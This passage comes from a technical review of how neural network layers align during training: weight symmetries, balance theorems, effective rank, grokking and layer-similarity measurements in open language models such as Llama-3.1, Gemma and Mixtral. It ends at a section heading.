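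The rows of AW_Q span the same subspace as the rows of W_Q, so the head reads from the same 64 dimensions of the stream and its projection kernels don't change. Composition scores don't change either, since they are computed from the QK and OV products. But depending on A, the effective rank of AW_Q can be 64, if all 64 singular values are equal, or close to 1, if one value dominates. The effective rank of W_Q alone is therefore a poor guide to what a head does. The effective rank of the QK matrix is more reliable in this respect because it doesn't depend on A.

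*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the full extent of this freedom. Without positional encoding, or with encodings added to the input, two attention layers with almost any weights compute the same function only if they differ by the order of their heads and by two such matrices in each head, one between queries and keys and one between values and outputs.

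Llama and many other recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, and the change of basis A has to commute with it. Tran and colleagues prove that A can then only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately, which leaves 64 free numbers in a 64-dimensional head instead of 4,096. Rescaling the 32 pairs by different factors can still change the effective rank of W_Q. RoPE does not restrict the change of basis for values and outputs. *GaugeQuant* (2026) adds that heads which share a value matrix, as they do in many recent models, must also share that change of basis.

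An element-wise activation function leaves much less freedom to change the weights without changing the output. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that a matrix inserted between the two layers of an MLP must pass through the activation unchanged, and in general only matrices that reorder the neurons do. With ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also preserves the output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) finds that each neuron in a Llama-style MLP can be rescaled in a similar way between the Up and Down matrices, while the Gate matrix stays fixed. Reordering neurons doesn't change any singular values, but rescaling them can change the effective rank of both matrices.

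Rotating the residual stream means rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it. *ARO* (2026) shows that this joint rotation preserves the network's function under RMSNorm, which only rescales each vector's length once any learned scales are folded into the matrices. The rotation cannot change the angle between two layers' directions in the stream, so same-side similarity is meaningful there, unlike in a plain linear network.

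| Change that preserves the function | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between two linear layers | Singular values, write-to-read alignment | Same-side similarity |
| Any invertible matrix between two linear layers | The product W₂W₁ | Singular values, effective rank, both kinds of similarity |
| Invertible matrix between queries and keys | QK matrix, read subspaces | Singular values, effective rank and leading directions of W_Q and W_K |
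| Rescaling of individual MLP neurons | The direction each neuron reads and writes | Singular values, effective rank and singular vectors |
| Joint rotation of the residual stream | Singular values, both kinds of similarity in the stream | Individual weights |

### How gradient descent balances linear layers

Although the function permits many weights, gradient descent doesn't reach them all equally easily. The proofs mostly use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the two-layer linear network, the loss depends only on the product W₂W₁. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to that product, the chain rule gives

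dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

Multiplying the first equation by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left gives −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ both times. Hence

W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt) = (dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ

Adding the transpose to each side turns the left into the rate of change of W₂ᵀW₂ and the right into that of W₁W₁ᵀ. These rates are equal, so the difference

D = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ

stays constant throughout training. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, use this argument for linear networks of any depth and any differentiable loss. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, show that only the two layers in question need to have no activation between them, while the rest of the network can be nonlinear.

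The eigenvectors of the first product are the read directions of W₂, and those of the second are the write directions of W₁. If D is zero, W₂ therefore reads exactly the directions that W₁ writes, with the same non-zero singular value for each direction. Researchers call such layers balanced, and their effective ranks are also equal.

With small starting weights, D starts small and soon becomes negligible compared with the learned weights. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at rate λ, drives D to zero. Both products in D shrink at an extra rate of 2λ, while the contributions from the loss still cancel, so D falls as e^(−2λt).

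Weight decay also favours balance directly, because it penalises the sum of all squared weights, and among all pairs of matrices with a given product, balanced pairs have the smallest sum. In the earlier example, the sum is 52 for the balanced pair (5² + 1² for each matrix) and about 2,502 for the rescaled pair. Rotating the balanced pair, however, keeps the sum at 52. In a plain linear network, weight decay therefore favours write-to-read alignment but neither favours nor penalises same-side similarity.

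Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found the conserved quantity for a single direction. If the first layer has strength a and the second has strength b, multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. By Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, a² − b² then stays constant during training. Layers that start with a tenfold difference in strength can therefore end up nearly equal. For example, if a starts at 0.1 and b at 0.01 and the network has to learn ab = 4, they end at about 2.001 and 1.999.

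Saxe and colleagues also describe how directions align. In a network with two weight matrices and uncorrelated inputs, the SVD of the correlation between inputs and targets splits the task into modes, each with its own input direction, output direction and strength. For each mode, the first layer has a vector of weights into the hidden neurons and the second has a vector of weights out of them. Gradient descent pulls the two vectors for the same mode towards each other and pushes vectors for different modes towards right angles. Saxe and colleagues get exact solutions by assuming that the vectors start out aligned, so their formulas do not prove that training aligns them. Simulations that started from small random weights still stayed close to the formulas.

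In their solution, the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength, so a network with small starting weights learns the modes one after another, strongest first. Once it has learned a mode of strength s, each of its L balanced layers has a corresponding singular value of s^(1/L). Suppose the task has two modes, of strengths 10,000 and 1. Each layer of a two-layer network then has singular values of 100 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.06, while each layer of a four-layer network has singular values of 10 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.36. The two networks compute the same function, so a difference in effective rank between networks of different depths need not mean that they compute different functions.

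### When the leading directions must align

Standard random weights are usually too large for D to be negligible at the start. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that the layers still align when a linear network with a single output is trained to sort inputs into two classes that a flat boundary can separate. The proof requires a loss, such as the logistic loss, that keeps falling as the output grows and never reaches a minimum. At the starting weights, the loss must be no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero, and the gradient must not be zero.

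Under gradient flow, every layer's weights then grow without limit. The difference D between neighbouring layers stays constant, so it becomes negligible relative to the weights. The last layer is a single row and so has rank 1, and near-balance makes each earlier layer approach a rank-1 matrix too. The cosine between each layer's leading write direction and the next layer's leading read direction approaches ±1.

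Ji and Telgarsky also give bounds that hold before the limit. Their lemma implies, for a layer with largest singular value σ₁,

stable rank ≤ 1 + C/σ₁² and squared cosine with the previous layer ≥ 1 − C/σ₁²

where C depends only on the starting weights. If C is 10 and σ₁ has reached 10, the stable rank is at most 1.1 and the squared cosine at least 0.9. If σ₁ is only 3, the second bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

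In this limit, low rank and high alignment appear together, and each layer passes a single number to the next. The layers are still not interchangeable. A middle layer takes its signal from one direction and sends it out along another, which the next layer reads. If we removed the middle layer, the next one would receive the signal along the first direction instead of the second, and the theorem does not imply that the two are similar.

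### Balance with ReLU neurons

A ReLU between two layers breaks most of this balance. Du and colleagues prove that gradient flow still conserves, for each neuron, the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. These differences are the diagonal entries of D. Conserving them keeps the sizes of neighbouring layers similar, but alignment also depends on the off-diagonal entries, which can now change.

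For layers joined through a ReLU, a low alignment score is not evidence that little information passes between them. For example, the first layer of a network with two hidden neurons might send x to one neuron and −x to the other, so its write direction is (1, −1)/√2. If the second layer adds the two outputs after the ReLU, its read direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the network computes |x|. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size, but the two directions are perpendicular, so write-to-read alignment is 0 even though the second layer uses everything it receives. If the second layer subtracted the outputs instead, the alignment would be 1 and the network would compute x.

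Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, derives how D changes in a ReLU network with biases and finite training steps. The paper is mainly about how a push on one layer affects what the others learn, and it uses this derivation to explain which neighbours line up. Lee trained five-layer networks on addition modulo 113, some of them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps. For a step size η and weight decay λ, one step changes D to

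(1 − ηλ)²D − η(1 − ηλ)(K + Kᵀ) + η²Q + noise

The first term is the discrete form of the decay in linear networks. With Lee's settings, it reduces the initial difference by a factor of e about every 5,000 steps. Q comes from the finite step size and is small when η is small. On average, the noise adds the same amount to every squared strength, which doesn't rotate any direction.

K is therefore the only term that can systematically keep the directions of the two layers apart. Its entry for neurons k and l is the average, over the training examples, of

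e_k · z_l · (m_l − m_k)

Here e_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron k's output, and z_l is the input to neuron l before the ReLU. The switch m is 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If two neurons are on for exactly the same examples, m_l − m_k is always 0 and their entry of K is 0. Without a ReLU, K is zero and the result for linear layers holds. Otherwise, weight decay and the ReLU term balance when D = −(K + Kᵀ)/(2λ). Neighbouring layers can still align if the difference D is small compared with their squared singular values.

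The mismatch arises because W₁W₁ᵀ includes everything the first layer sends to its neurons, while the second layer receives only the output of neurons that are on. Lee measures the problem with an off-ratio, which is the fraction of the signal along a layer's strongest write direction, measured by squared size, that arrives at switched-off neurons. The following table gives averages over 512 SGLD networks late in training. Unrelated directions would have an alignment of about 0.05.

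| Layers | Off-ratio of the earlier layer | Alignment of leading directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Layers 2 and 3 did not line up. When singular values are nearly equal, layers can share a subspace even if their individual directions do not match, so Lee also compared the five strongest directions as a group. The overlap was still at chance. The order of the three pairs fits the theory, though there are only three. Across networks, the off-ratio explained little of how well a given pair lined up, with correlations between −0.37 and 0.09. Lee's explanation is that a high off-ratio allows a mismatch but does not determine its size.

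Noise lowers the scores of the other two pairs. In Lee's model, each layer is a learned matrix plus random noise, and a learned direction becomes visible only when its strength exceeds a threshold that depends on the noise. If the strength is ρ times the threshold and the learned parts are perfectly aligned, the measured alignment of two wide square layers approaches 1 − 1/ρ². At twice the threshold, it is 0.75. A middling score can therefore come from noisy weights or from layers that share only part of what they use.

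### Alignment from depth alone

Some alignment arises without training. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) study the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a network's output changes for small changes in its input. In a ReLU network without skip connections, the Jacobian at a given input is the product of all the weight matrices, with the rows of switched-off neurons set to zero. They split such a product into a later part A and an earlier part B, and prove that if the singular values of A are widely separated, the leading write directions of AB are close to those of A for almost any fixed B.

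For example, let A multiply the first coordinate by some strength and leave the second alone, and let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The leading write direction of B is 58° from the first axis. If A's strength is 2, the leading write direction of AB is 32° from that axis. If the strength is 100, the angle is 0.6°, because A stretches the first coordinate so much that the second hardly matters. To first order, this angle is proportional to the ratio of A's smaller singular value to its larger one.

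Haas and colleagues also prove that the singular values of a product of random layers spread further apart as the number of layers grows. They compared the write directions of the second half of a random linear network with those of the whole network, using a correlation that is high when directions of the same rank match. The correlation was 0.26 for two layers, 0.49 for ten and 0.84 for twenty. Similar leading directions in the Jacobians of long stretches of a network are therefore weak evidence that training has aligned its layers. The result doesn't extend to single weight matrices, because two neighbouring random layers still have only chance alignment.

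The theorem holds in the limit of great depth. Haas and colleagues apply it to training only as an approximation, and say they have not combined their results into a rigorous account of training. They also show that exact balance can persist with switches if the switches are fixed and the masked matrices start balanced. In a real ReLU network the switches depend on the input, which is why K appears in Lee's equation.

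### Transformers, Adam and finite training

None of these theorems implies that neighbouring layers of a transformer align. Balance requires two matrices that affect the network only through their product. In a transformer, the value and output matrices of a single head meet this condition, as do its query and key matrices if there is no RoPE. The derivation for linear layers carries over to these pairs, so we should expect matching singular values within a head. An early head's output matrix and a later head's query matrix also multiply each other, but the residual stream between them carries everything else the network has written to it, so inserting A and A⁻¹ there would disturb other layers. Only the joint rotation remains, and it provides no conserved difference like D because it leaves all sizes unchanged. Normalisation complicates this further by rescaling the signal by an amount that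 depends on the input.

Most language models also train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide the gradient of each weight by a running average of that gradient's size. The proof of balance relies on the same matrix G appearing in both updates, and after this division the two sides no longer cancel. AdamW's weight decay still shrinks D, but there is no equivalent proof for the gradient part. Lee finds that the equation holds approximately late in AdamW training, when the divisor is nearly the same for most weights. The layers of those networks aligned almost completely, but much of this happened before the approximation applied.

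Even in the linear classifiers of Ji and Telgarsky, the layers take infinitely long to align completely, and they approach alignment slowly. Once they are nearly aligned, the logistic loss falls exponentially with the product of their largest singular values, so that product only has to double for the loss to fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. In a four-layer network, this doubling raises each layer's largest singular value, σ₁, by about 19% and shrinks the bound on the remaining misalignment, C/σ₁², by 29%.

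## Measurements taken while networks train

No theorem establishes whether the layers of a practical network align, so researchers have measured alignment. They save copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training and compute the SVD of every matrix in each copy. Yunis, Patel and colleagues did this in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (2024) for networks that process images, speech and text, and for small transformers that learn arithmetic. David Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), presents the study again with further experiments. Effective rank fell during training in nearly every weight matrix, but neighbouring layers of the larger networks aligned only weakly.

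### The networks and the two measures

The study has four larger networks. The last column of the table lists the parts whose directions Yunis and colleagues compared.

| Network | Task | Comparison between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | Classify small photos (CIFAR-10) | One layer's output with the centre of the next layer's filters |
| UNet, an image generator | Generate handwritten digits (MNIST) | The same |
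| LSTM, a recurrent network | Transcribe speech (LibriSpeech) | One of four stacked matrices in each layer |
| 12-layer transformer, width 768 | Predict Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) | Query with key, value with output, and each later step through the MLP to the next attention layer |

Yunis and colleagues cite Roy and Vetterli for effective rank, but print a formula that divides the entropy H by the rank of the matrix instead of taking its exponential. Within one matrix, this value rises and falls with the usual effective rank, exp(H), but makes changes look smaller. If exp(H) halves from 618 to 309, H falls by only 11%. The formula also makes matrices of different sizes hard to compare, because a flat spectrum scores 0.065 at rank 64 and 0.012 at rank 512. The plots for VGG-16 show blocks of layers with different values, which Yunis and colleagues attribute to the layers' different widths.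 The printed formula would produce such blocks even if all the spectra were flat.

They measure write-to-read alignment as |cos(u_i, v_i′)|, which compares directions of the same order. They plot it for i up to 100 and average the first ten values into a single score. This can miss alignment between directions of different orders, but in an example for which Yunis plots all the pairs, most of the alignment is between directions of the same order.

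Yunis and colleagues make two other choices that favour high alignment scores. They use the centre of each convolutional filter, because the edges aligned less well, and the LSTM matrix with the highest alignment. These choices are therefore unlikely to explain weak alignment in these networks. However, they leave out the paths that residual connections create between distant layers. They also present their results as curves and heat maps without tabulated values, so the evidence shows the direction and timing of changes more clearly than their size.

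### Effective rank and grokking

In grokking, a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Its error on new examples stays high, then suddenly drops. Yunis and colleagues reproduced this with a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). They varied the strength of weight decay and the share of all possible sums in the training data.

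| Share of sums | Weight decay | Performance on new sums | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Stays poor | Stays high |
| 30% | 1.0 | Improves late and suddenly | Falls at the same moment |
| 70% | None | Improves gradually | Falls |
| 90% | None | Good | Low from early in training |

In the run that grokked, the effective rank of all the weight matrices fell at the same time. Yunis found the same pattern in a 12-layer MLP that classifies handwritten digits.

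Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network trained on modular addition represents numbers through sines and cosines of a few frequencies. Each frequency needs two directions, for its sine and cosine, so a solution with five frequencies needs ten. Once the network relies on this method instead of memorised answers, weight decay can shrink the other directions, which lowers the effective rank, without raising the loss.

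A network can also reach such a solution without weight decay, as the one trained on 90% of the sums did. Both this network and the grokked one generalised and had low effective rank, but the overall size of their weights was very different. Many singular values stayed above 1 in the network trained on 90% of the sums, whereas most in the grokked network were close to zero.

Still, the coincidence in time doesn't show that low rank causes generalisation, because learning the general method may cause both. Yunis and colleagues acknowledge that high-rank solutions might also generalise. If the effective rank of two matrices falls at the same time, that isn't evidence that they work together, because weight decay acts on every matrix at once and effective rank doesn't measure the directions of their singular vectors.

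The alignment measure compares directions. In the grokking transformer, alignment between the embedding (the matrix that turns tokens into vectors) and the first attention matrix began early among directions of medium strength and gradually spread to the strongest ones. In the digit classifier, the rank fell similarly, but alignment did not spread this way.

### Weight decay in larger networks

The four larger networks had no sudden transition. Their strongest singular values grew faster than the rest, and effective rank declined in nearly all matrices. Yunis and colleagues also removed the weaker half of the directions from every matrix except the final layer's, and the networks performed almost as well as before.

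They then trained each network with several strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 0.1 for VGG-16 and from 0 to 10 for the others. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank, until the decay was so strong that the weights collapsed towards zero.

Weight decay alone shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, which leaves effective rank unchanged. Effective rank falls during training because the gradient keeps restoring the directions that reduce the loss while weight decay shrinks the others. The earlier spectrum of one 10 and nine 1s, for example, has an effective rank of 5.66. If the gradient holds the largest value at 10 while the others shrink to 0.5, the effective rank falls to 3.67.

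Lower effective rank went with better performance only up to a point. Yunis reports that networks could perform better with moderate weight decay than with none, and that networks with much lower rank still generalised, but performance collapsed when the rank became too low. He suggests that the minimum workable rank depends on the task, because a language model may have to memorise facts about rare words while a classifier with ten classes may not. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a Llama-style language model with 257 million parameters, trained with a form of weight decay designed to produce low-rank matrices. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank but raised the loss on held-out text.

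### True and random labels

A network can memorise random labels for its training photos, though this doesn't help it classify new photos. Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data, once with true labels and once with random ones. Both versions reached zero training error.

The middle layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels than with random ones. Their leading directions stayed aligned when the labels were true, but with random labels the layers aligned early in training and later lost that alignment. Only the labels differed, so differences in weight decay cannot explain the result. This makes it stronger evidence than the grokking runs that the measures depend on what a network has learned. A more likely explanation is that photos of the same class share features, so a few directions can serve many of them.

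Yunis suggests that the layers may need to align to pass signals from input to output. But the network with random labels also classified every training photo, even though its layers did not stay aligned. Here too, a low score does not mean that little information passes.

The thesis extends the comparison to VGG-16 and the LSTM, with similar results but weaker alignment. The LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly, so its two versions also differed in how well they fit their training data.

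### Weak alignment between neighbouring layers

In the larger networks with ordinary training settings, the leading directions of neighbouring layers aligned slightly soon after training began. The 2024 paper says this alignment became more diffuse over time, and the thesis says it "develops and disappears". Effective rank kept falling meanwhile. If the fall depended on aligned layers, as it does in the simplest linear theory, one would expect the alignment to last.

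The transformer had a repeating band of higher alignment across its depth, which Yunis and colleagues attribute to the query and key matrices. This transformer does not use RoPE, so balance theory predicts alignment between these two matrices, though the theory's proofs do not cover AdamW. Chance may also contribute, because a head's query and key matrices share a 64-dimensional space, where two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.10, compared with 0.029 in the 768-dimensional residual stream.

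The query and key matrices in an attention head belong to the same layer. Their alignment affects how strongly the head attends to different tokens, but it is not evidence that one layer uses an earlier layer's output.

Several changes to training strengthened alignment:

- In an MLP trained on CIFAR-10, alignment was slightly stronger with smaller starting weights and also increased with the learning rate. Both results agree with theory for linear networks.
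- The transformer's leading directions aligned tightly at the highest weight decay, 10, which is 100 times the value in its ordinary training. The other networks did not align tightly at any setting.
- Among the Pythia language models, which Yunis studied at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the larger models had higher alignment scores. Chance alignment falls as models get wider, so it can't explain this increase.

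Two published versions of the abstract for the workshop paper *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describe the link between alignment and singular values differently. In one version, large singular values grow "despite weak alignment" between neighbouring layers. In the version on the conference website, this growth "correlates with increased alignment".

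The full results support "despite weak alignment" for the larger networks, where alignment weakened while effective rank kept falling. A correlation better describes the results for the grokking transformer and the MLP with true labels. Both versions also state that weight decay promotes alignment, without limiting this to particular networks. The thesis makes a more cautious claim, reporting tight alignment only in the transformer with the highest weight decay.

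### A small fall in a language model

In the 12-layer language model that Manna and colleagues trained, the effective rank of the attention matrices fell by only 3 to 7% over 30,000 steps, far less than in the grokking transformer. This may be because they defined effective rank by the 99% energy count, which depends mainly on the many weak directions near the cut-off. A few directions can therefore become much stronger while the count hardly changes.

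To see how large this effect can be, take the random 768 by 768 matrix again and triple its ten largest singular values. The approximate results are:

| Definition | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values holding 99% of the energy | 592 | 571 | −4% |
| Effective rank | 618 | 577 | −7% |
| Entropy divided by rank | 0.0084 | 0.0083 | −1% |
| Stable rank | 192 | 30 | −84% |

A fall to between 550 and 575 could therefore accompany a large change in the leading directions. Stable rank is more sensitive to such a change. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of attention matrices dropped sharply early in language training and then levelled off. Models that first trained on symbolic data generally began language training with a lower stable rank. During the symbolic training, stable rank kept falling on formal logical derivations but soon levelled off on other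 symbolic tasks.

But the definition cannot explain most of the contrast with grokking, because most singular values in the grokked network were near zero and its 99% count would also have fallen sharply. The difference in tasks is probably an important reason, since modular addition has a solution that needs few directions and predicting ordinary text has no comparable solution.

Weight decay also differed, at 1.0 in the grokking run and 0.1 in the language model. Manna and colleagues list a warm-up of 32,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises to its maximum of 0.0002, so it was still rising at step 30,000. With these settings, weight decay would have shrunk a direction that received no gradient by only about 25% over the whole run, so weak directions could have remained even if the model did not need them.

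The language model's behaviour changed during this period. Manna and colleagues tested whether it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and place the main phase of structure formation at around steps 5,000 to 7,000. By then, the model had settled into many correct preferences and some wrong ones. But effective rank declined steadily across all layers, without the sudden drop seen in grokking. The size of the weights began to differ between layers at around steps 4,000 to 6,000, so this simpler measure followed the change in behaviour more closely than effective rank did in this model.

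### Changes that effective rank misses

A layer's weights can keep changing after the shape of their spectrum, and with it their effective rank, has nearly settled. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) compares checkpoints of GPT-2 and Llama models with the final weights. The cosine between the current and final lists of singular values soon came close to 1, while the cosine between the weights themselves rose much more slowly. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because two lists of positive numbers in descending order usually have a fairly high cosine. For example, the spectrum of a random square matrix has a cosine of about 0.85 with a completely flat spectrum.

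*GRRR* (2026) examines language models before and after two kinds of training that follow the main training run. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good outputs. Both left the singular values almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behaved differently. Because effective rank is computed from the singular values, a model's behavior can change while its effective rank stays nearly the same.

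Directions can also differ between networks that learn the same task. Yunis and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared the first part of training and then separated. If they separated late enough, the same layer in both networks had similar leading singular vectors, and averaging their weights gave a network that still worked. Pairs with different starting weights had neither property, even when they saw the data in the same order. The two networks in such a pair may still have computed the same thing, because separate networks can number or orient their hidden units differently.

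Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether a network learns better when its starting weights have a spectrum like that of trained models. They measured eleven trained GPT-2-style models, then trained new 24-layer models for 90,000 steps, changing only the starting weights. One method adjusted both the size of each matrix and how quickly its singular values fell off. The resulting model had a perplexity of 22.24 on held-out text, worse than the 21.68 reached with ordinary random weights. A version with more realistic weight sizes reached 21.93.

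Garbers and Oh used one main random seed, so differences this small could be noise, but they saw no sign of the benefit they were looking for. The spectra they imposed also only roughly matched those of the finished models. Effective rank in the finished models dropped in the last few layers, whereas the printed formula concentrates the spectrum most in the first layers and leaves the last one unchanged. The experiment therefore does not rule out a benefit from a closer match. Garbers and Oh conclude that reusing what a trained model has learned probably requires more than the size of its matrices and the shape of their spectra. Copying the weights of a Chinese GPT-2 model, which also preserves the directions, gave the same perplexity as ordinary random weights, 21.68, even though the new model had to learn English with a different vocabulary.

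## Measurements of finished language models

Developers of large language models rarely publish checkpoints from training, so researchers often have only the final weights. In most of the models they have surveyed, neighbouring layers resemble each other far more than expected by chance. But the resemblance may be limited to a few leading directions of each matrix, and part of it may come from a direction that carries no information about the input.

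### Similar neighbours and clusters of layers

Min and Wang applied DOCS, their column-matching score, to open models from several developers, including Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-1.5. They compared the query, key, value, output, Up and Down matrices, each across every pair of layers. In Gemma-2-27B, neighbouring layers scored highest and the scores fell with distance, but rose again between the first and last layers. Min and Wang suggest that these layers resemble each other because both lie close to the token embeddings. They found similar patterns in the other models. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random weights had none, so the pattern comes from training.

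Some layers form clusters. In the Up matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs of layers within layers 7 to 12 have similarity scores about twice as high as other pairs. The value matrices have a cluster at middle depth, around layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 in both Gemma models, and usually a weaker one in the last layers. Llama-3.1-70B has several clusters.

A score twice the usual one may still be low. The chance level for these Up matrices is about 0.06. If most pairs of layers score near that level, the cluster scores about 0.12, so a typical neuron shares only 1.4% of its squared length with its best match. When Min and Wang averaged over all pairs of neurons instead of taking the best match, the clear structure disappeared, as we should expect if each neuron resembles only a few neurons in the other layer.

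Min and Wang compared each layer of the Yi, Llama and Gemma base models with the same layer after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Every score was high, above 0.7. They conclude that the tuned models keep most of the base models' knowledge. This is plausible, but small changes in weights can still change behaviour considerably.

Min and Wang found that in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the weights of layer 9 closely match those of layer 25, layer 10 matches layer 26, and so on. They suspect that the developers repeated a block of layers to save training costs. The match did not appear when they compared the layers' outputs on three texts using linear CKA. Two layers with nearly the same weights can produce different outputs because they receive different inputs.

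Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has eight alternative MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to two of them. In many layers, one expert differed clearly from the rest. Min and Wang suggest that this expert may have received a much larger share of the training data, but testing that would require counts of the tokens each expert received.

### Why a sharper heatmap is not a better index

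To compare DOCS with other indices, Min and Wang calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for each heatmap of layer similarities. They left out each layer's comparison with itself, divided every row by its sum, and averaged the rows' coefficients. DOCS scored highest, at 0.0745, compared with 0.0617 for linear HSIC (a relative of linear CKA), 0.0488 for linear CKA and 0.0098 for CCA. They take this as evidence that DOCS reveals structure better.

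A high Gini coefficient only shows that the scores are unequal. Scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have a coefficient of about 0.33, more than four times that of DOCS. The coefficient also depends on the zero point of the scale. If linear CKA scores average 0.8, subtracting 0.4 from each doubles the coefficient to about 0.098, higher than that of DOCS, but does not change which layers are most alike.

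Many of the linear CKA scores lie between 0.78 and 0.80, and Min and Wang attribute this to nearly orthogonal weight matrices. The shape of the matrices is enough to explain it. For two independent random matrices with n rows and m columns, linear CKA is approximately

m / (m + n)

With 4,096 inputs and 14,336 neurons, this gives 0.78, so these scores are close to chance.

Min and Wang also test directly for orthogonality and report that the columns of most query and output matrices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are closer to perpendicular than those of a slightly perturbed identity matrix. By their formula, the average absolute cosine between columns of that perturbed matrix is about 0.036. Independent random columns with the same number of entries average 0.012, so a random matrix would also pass this test.

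Another of their experiments provides better evidence for DOCS. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version and with a randomly initialised copy, then divided the score for the tuned version by the score for the random copy. This ratio was about ten times higher for DOCS than for the other indices. Most of that advantage comes from DOCS's low chance level. Linear CKA has a chance level of 0.78 and cannot exceed 1, so its ratio is at most about 1.3. The experiment shows that DOCS can distinguish closely related weights from unrelated ones, but not whether it correctly ranks layers that are only moderately alike, as most layers within a model are.

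### Leading directions in Llama-3.1-8B

Jeong and colleagues compared the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the absolute cosine between these vectors for each kind of matrix, averaged over the 31 neighbouring pairs. The value expected by chance is about 0.012. "Near chance" means they report that the leading vectors are about as scattered across the layers as random ones.

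| Matrix | Contact with the residual stream | Leading read directions | Leading write directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Reads | 0.82 | Near chance |
| Key | Reads | 0.77 | Near chance |
| Value | Reads | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Gate | Reads | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Up | Reads | 0.61 | Near chance |
| Output | Writes | Near chance | 0.89 |
| Down | Writes | Near chance | 0.70 |

Every matrix except the value matrix is similar to its counterpart in the neighbouring layer on the side that reads from or writes to the residual stream, where all layers share one set of coordinates. The other side of each matrix uses coordinates internal to its layer, so a low cosine similarity there doesn't show that the layers do different things.

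This explains where similarity is possible, but not why it occurs. The value matrix also reads from the stream, yet its leading read directions are only weakly similar. Jeong and colleagues attribute this weak similarity to the lack of a nonlinear function acting directly on the matrix's output, and they test the idea by changing the architecture.

The choice of basis between a head's value and output matrices is free, which could also make the value matrix's leading direction somewhat arbitrary, but this choice does not affect the product of the two matrices. The product's leading write directions are very similar between neighbouring layers (0.80), while its read directions show only moderate structure across the layers. The weak similarity between the value matrices' read directions is therefore probably not just an effect of the choice of basis.

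Min and Wang's clusters of value matrices are consistent with the low cosine. DOCS matches each of the matrix's 1,024 columns with its closest counterpart in the other matrix, whereas Jeong and colleagues compare only the leading direction. They also average over all depths, which can hide a cluster in the middle.

The directions can turn considerably with depth even where the cosines are high. A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of 35°, so three such turns in the same plane would be enough to make two directions perpendicular.

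The pattern also holds in GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but in Gemma-3-12B the output and Down matrices have little similarity in their write directions. ResNet-50, an image network, fits the explanation only partly. Neighbouring convolutions that read from its residual stream have an average cosine of 0.59, compared with 0.09 for those that neither read from nor write to it. However, the write directions of neighbouring convolutions that write to the stream are no more similar than expected by chance.

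Jeong and colleagues then compared individual attention heads in 12 models. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so they matched each head with the most similar one in the next layer. They estimated the chance level by simulating the same choice with random vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query score fell from 0.82 for the whole matrix to 0.37 for single heads, and the output score fell from 0.89 to 0.21. The single-head scores are still ten and six times chance, respectively. In all 12 models, value heads were the least similar of the heads that read from the stream.

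Models vary considerably, though. Qwen2.5-1.5B has whole-matrix cosines of only 0.20 for queries and 0.14 for keys, and Jeong and colleagues have not found out why. In OLMo-2-1B, the value matrices (0.53) are more similar than the query matrices (0.42).

### A few strong matches in GPT-2

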